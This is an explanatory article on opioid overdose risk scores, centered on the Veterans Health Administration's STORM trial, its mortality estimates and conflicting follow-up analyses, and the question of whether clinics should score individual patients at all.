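The trial's ISRCTN registration, *Evaluation of a Veterans Health Administration tool and policy*, records the hypothesis that STORM would reduce serious adverse events such as overdoses. It did not reduce them, and about 12.2% of patients had one with or without the mandate. The mandate was associated with 22% lower odds of death from any cause within 127 days (odds ratio 0.78; 95% confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.94), but the researchers added deaths as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun.

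A review may bring more overdoses and falls to doctors' attention, and the extra records would hide a real reduction in these events. Death counts avoid this problem because the agency learns of deaths wherever they occur. But the raw death rates were almost the same, 6.9% with the mandate and 6.7% without it, and the benefit appears only after adjustment for differences between centers, patients and months. A stepped-wedge trial needs this adjustment because the period with the mandate always comes after the period without it, but adjusting makes the result depend more on the statistical model.

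Li, Barr and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Mandated Case Review Policy on Opioid Discontinuation and Mortality*, analyzed 10,685 patients in the trial who were on long-term opioids. Mandated case review reduced opioid discontinuation by 11.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 7.0 to 15.3) and mortality by 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.6). A high score therefore led to fewer patients losing their medication, probably because the required response was a discussion of their whole treatment. The reviews could also have changed other parts of their care, so the result doesn't show that continuing opioids saved lives.

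Rastegar's *Case Review was Associated with Increased Mortality Among Patients Prescribed Opioids* summarizes an analysis that found the opposite effect on deaths in a different group, 28,251 veterans newly diagnosed with OUD during the trial. Those diagnosed at centers with the expanded mandate had about 1.7 times the odds of dying within 90 days (95% confidence interval, 1.06 to 2.87). Among patients who had received an opioid before the diagnosis but not after it, the odds were 5.9 times as high (1.9 to 18.6).

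Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped these patients' opioids too quickly or lacked the resources to support them. The second figure is weaker because the researchers chose the subgroup after the trial, and the mandate could have changed which patients stopped receiving opioids. The analysis also grouped patients by their center, whether or not a team had reviewed them. Even so, a hospital copying STORM should watch this group closely and have addiction treatment ready before it starts the reviews.

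### The score or the review

The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the score, because patients in both groups had STORM scores. The expansion changed who got the "very high" risk label and a mandatory review, so the trial tested the label and the review together.

The reviews alone can't easily explain the main estimate either. Only 29.8% of patients under the mandate had a recorded review, compared with 4.2% of the others. Given an odds ratio of 0.78 and a death rate of 6.9% under the mandate, about 8.7% would have died without it. About 26 extra reviews per 100 patients would therefore have had to prevent 1.8 deaths, or roughly four in five of those expected among the patients reviewed. That is hard to believe unless the teams picked patients in far more danger than average. At the cautious end of the confidence interval, they would have had to prevent only about one in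 five. The true effect may be smaller than the estimated 22% reduction in odds, or the label may have changed care without a formal review.

A health system could isolate the score's contribution by giving every clinic time for the same number of reviews and randomly assigning how each clinic chooses which patients to review. Some clinics would use the score, others a simple rule such as choosing patients on a high opioid dose and a sedative, and others their doctors' referrals. AHRQ reports that STORM found nearly twice as many of the patients who went on to have an event as earlier methods did, which is some reason to expect the score to do well.

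Ward, Weeda and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced models for improved prediction of opioid-related overdose and suicide events*, criticize STORM for learning from a single year of data and for combining overdose and suicide, which can have different causes and need different responses. Their model predicts the two separately and had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.77 for a version of STORM refitted to the same data. Its 100,000 highest scores captured 72% of suicide-related events, compared with 49.7% for the refitted STORM. They also added new inputs, so separating the outcomes may account for only part of the gain.

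McElfresh and colleagues add that the agency had updated STORM only once, with data from 2014 and 2015, and that it predicted less well for older, female and non-white veterans. AHRQ describes the model as periodically recalibrated, which suggests more frequent updates.

### Watching for drift and hearing objections

STORM's history shows why a score needs checking after launch. Ward and colleagues report that among veterans who died of an overdose, the share who had received a prescription opioid in the previous 90 days fell from 54% in 2010 to 26% in 2016. A model trained on the 2010 deaths would reflect a different pattern of overdose from the one seen in 2016.

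A hospital can check calibration every few months and decide in advance what result would make it recalibrate the score or turn it off. Because doctors' responses to the score change the outcomes, the hospital also needs to record those responses. A fall in recorded overdoses among high-scoring patients is a good sign if they received naloxone, but a bad one if they lost their prescriptions and moved to a hospital that the data don't cover.

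Patients' objections can reveal errors that don't show up in accuracy figures. A useful process would show patients the score and the prescriptions behind it, and let them explain an accurate but misleading entry, such as six prescribers who all work at one clinic. It would need a named clinician with the authority to set the score aside, and a short supply of medication to prevent withdrawal while the objection is reviewed. If many successful objections came from cancer patients, for example, the hospital would know to study that group next.

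### Whether to score individuals at all

A state could skip most of this work by turning off the scores and showing clinicians only the list of prescriptions. It could keep a few specific alerts, such as one for an opioid and a sedative prescribed by different doctors. Unlike a score of 640, an alert like that gives the doctor the reason for concern and suggests something to do.

Simple rules miss many people, which is the main argument for keeping models. *Protocol for a Single-Arm Pilot Clinical Trial*, the plan for testing another overdose model in practice, cites a finding that Medicare's rule-based criteria failed to identify 70% of the beneficiaries who overdosed. Epic's score, however, missed 92% of events at its chosen cutoff. The two figures cover different outcomes and patients, so they don't show which method is better, but they do show that replacing a rule with a model doesn't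 guarantee that a clinic will find more of the people at risk.

Nicole Fitzgerald, a drug-trends researcher at Columbia University, told Filter that the most promising uses of this technology are at the level of populations and the drug supply. For example, testing wastewater can show which drugs are spreading in a town. A false warning there means a health department hands out some naloxone early, while a wrong patient score may lead a doctor to deny that patient pain treatment. Wastewater testing also covers people who never see a doctor, though it can't identify who needs help.

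Community-wide programs can fail too. The same pilot protocol cites a large randomized trial in which campaigns to promote naloxone and addiction treatment and reduce stigma did not significantly lower opioid overdose deaths.

Whether to use a score depends on the action it would guide. A clinic with enough naloxone can offer it to everyone who takes opioids and doesn't need a score. Team reviews are scarce, so a score is useful for allocating them if it picks patients better than a simple rule. For refusing prescriptions, the plain list is the better default, because no opioid score has been shown to identify patients who would be safer without their medication.

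States that already use NarxCare could test that default fairly cheaply. A state could turn off the scores in one randomly chosen group of counties at a time, leave the prescription records in place, and compare overdoses, deaths, lost prescriptions and addiction treatment before and after. The Veterans Health Administration used a similar design when it expanded its reviews.
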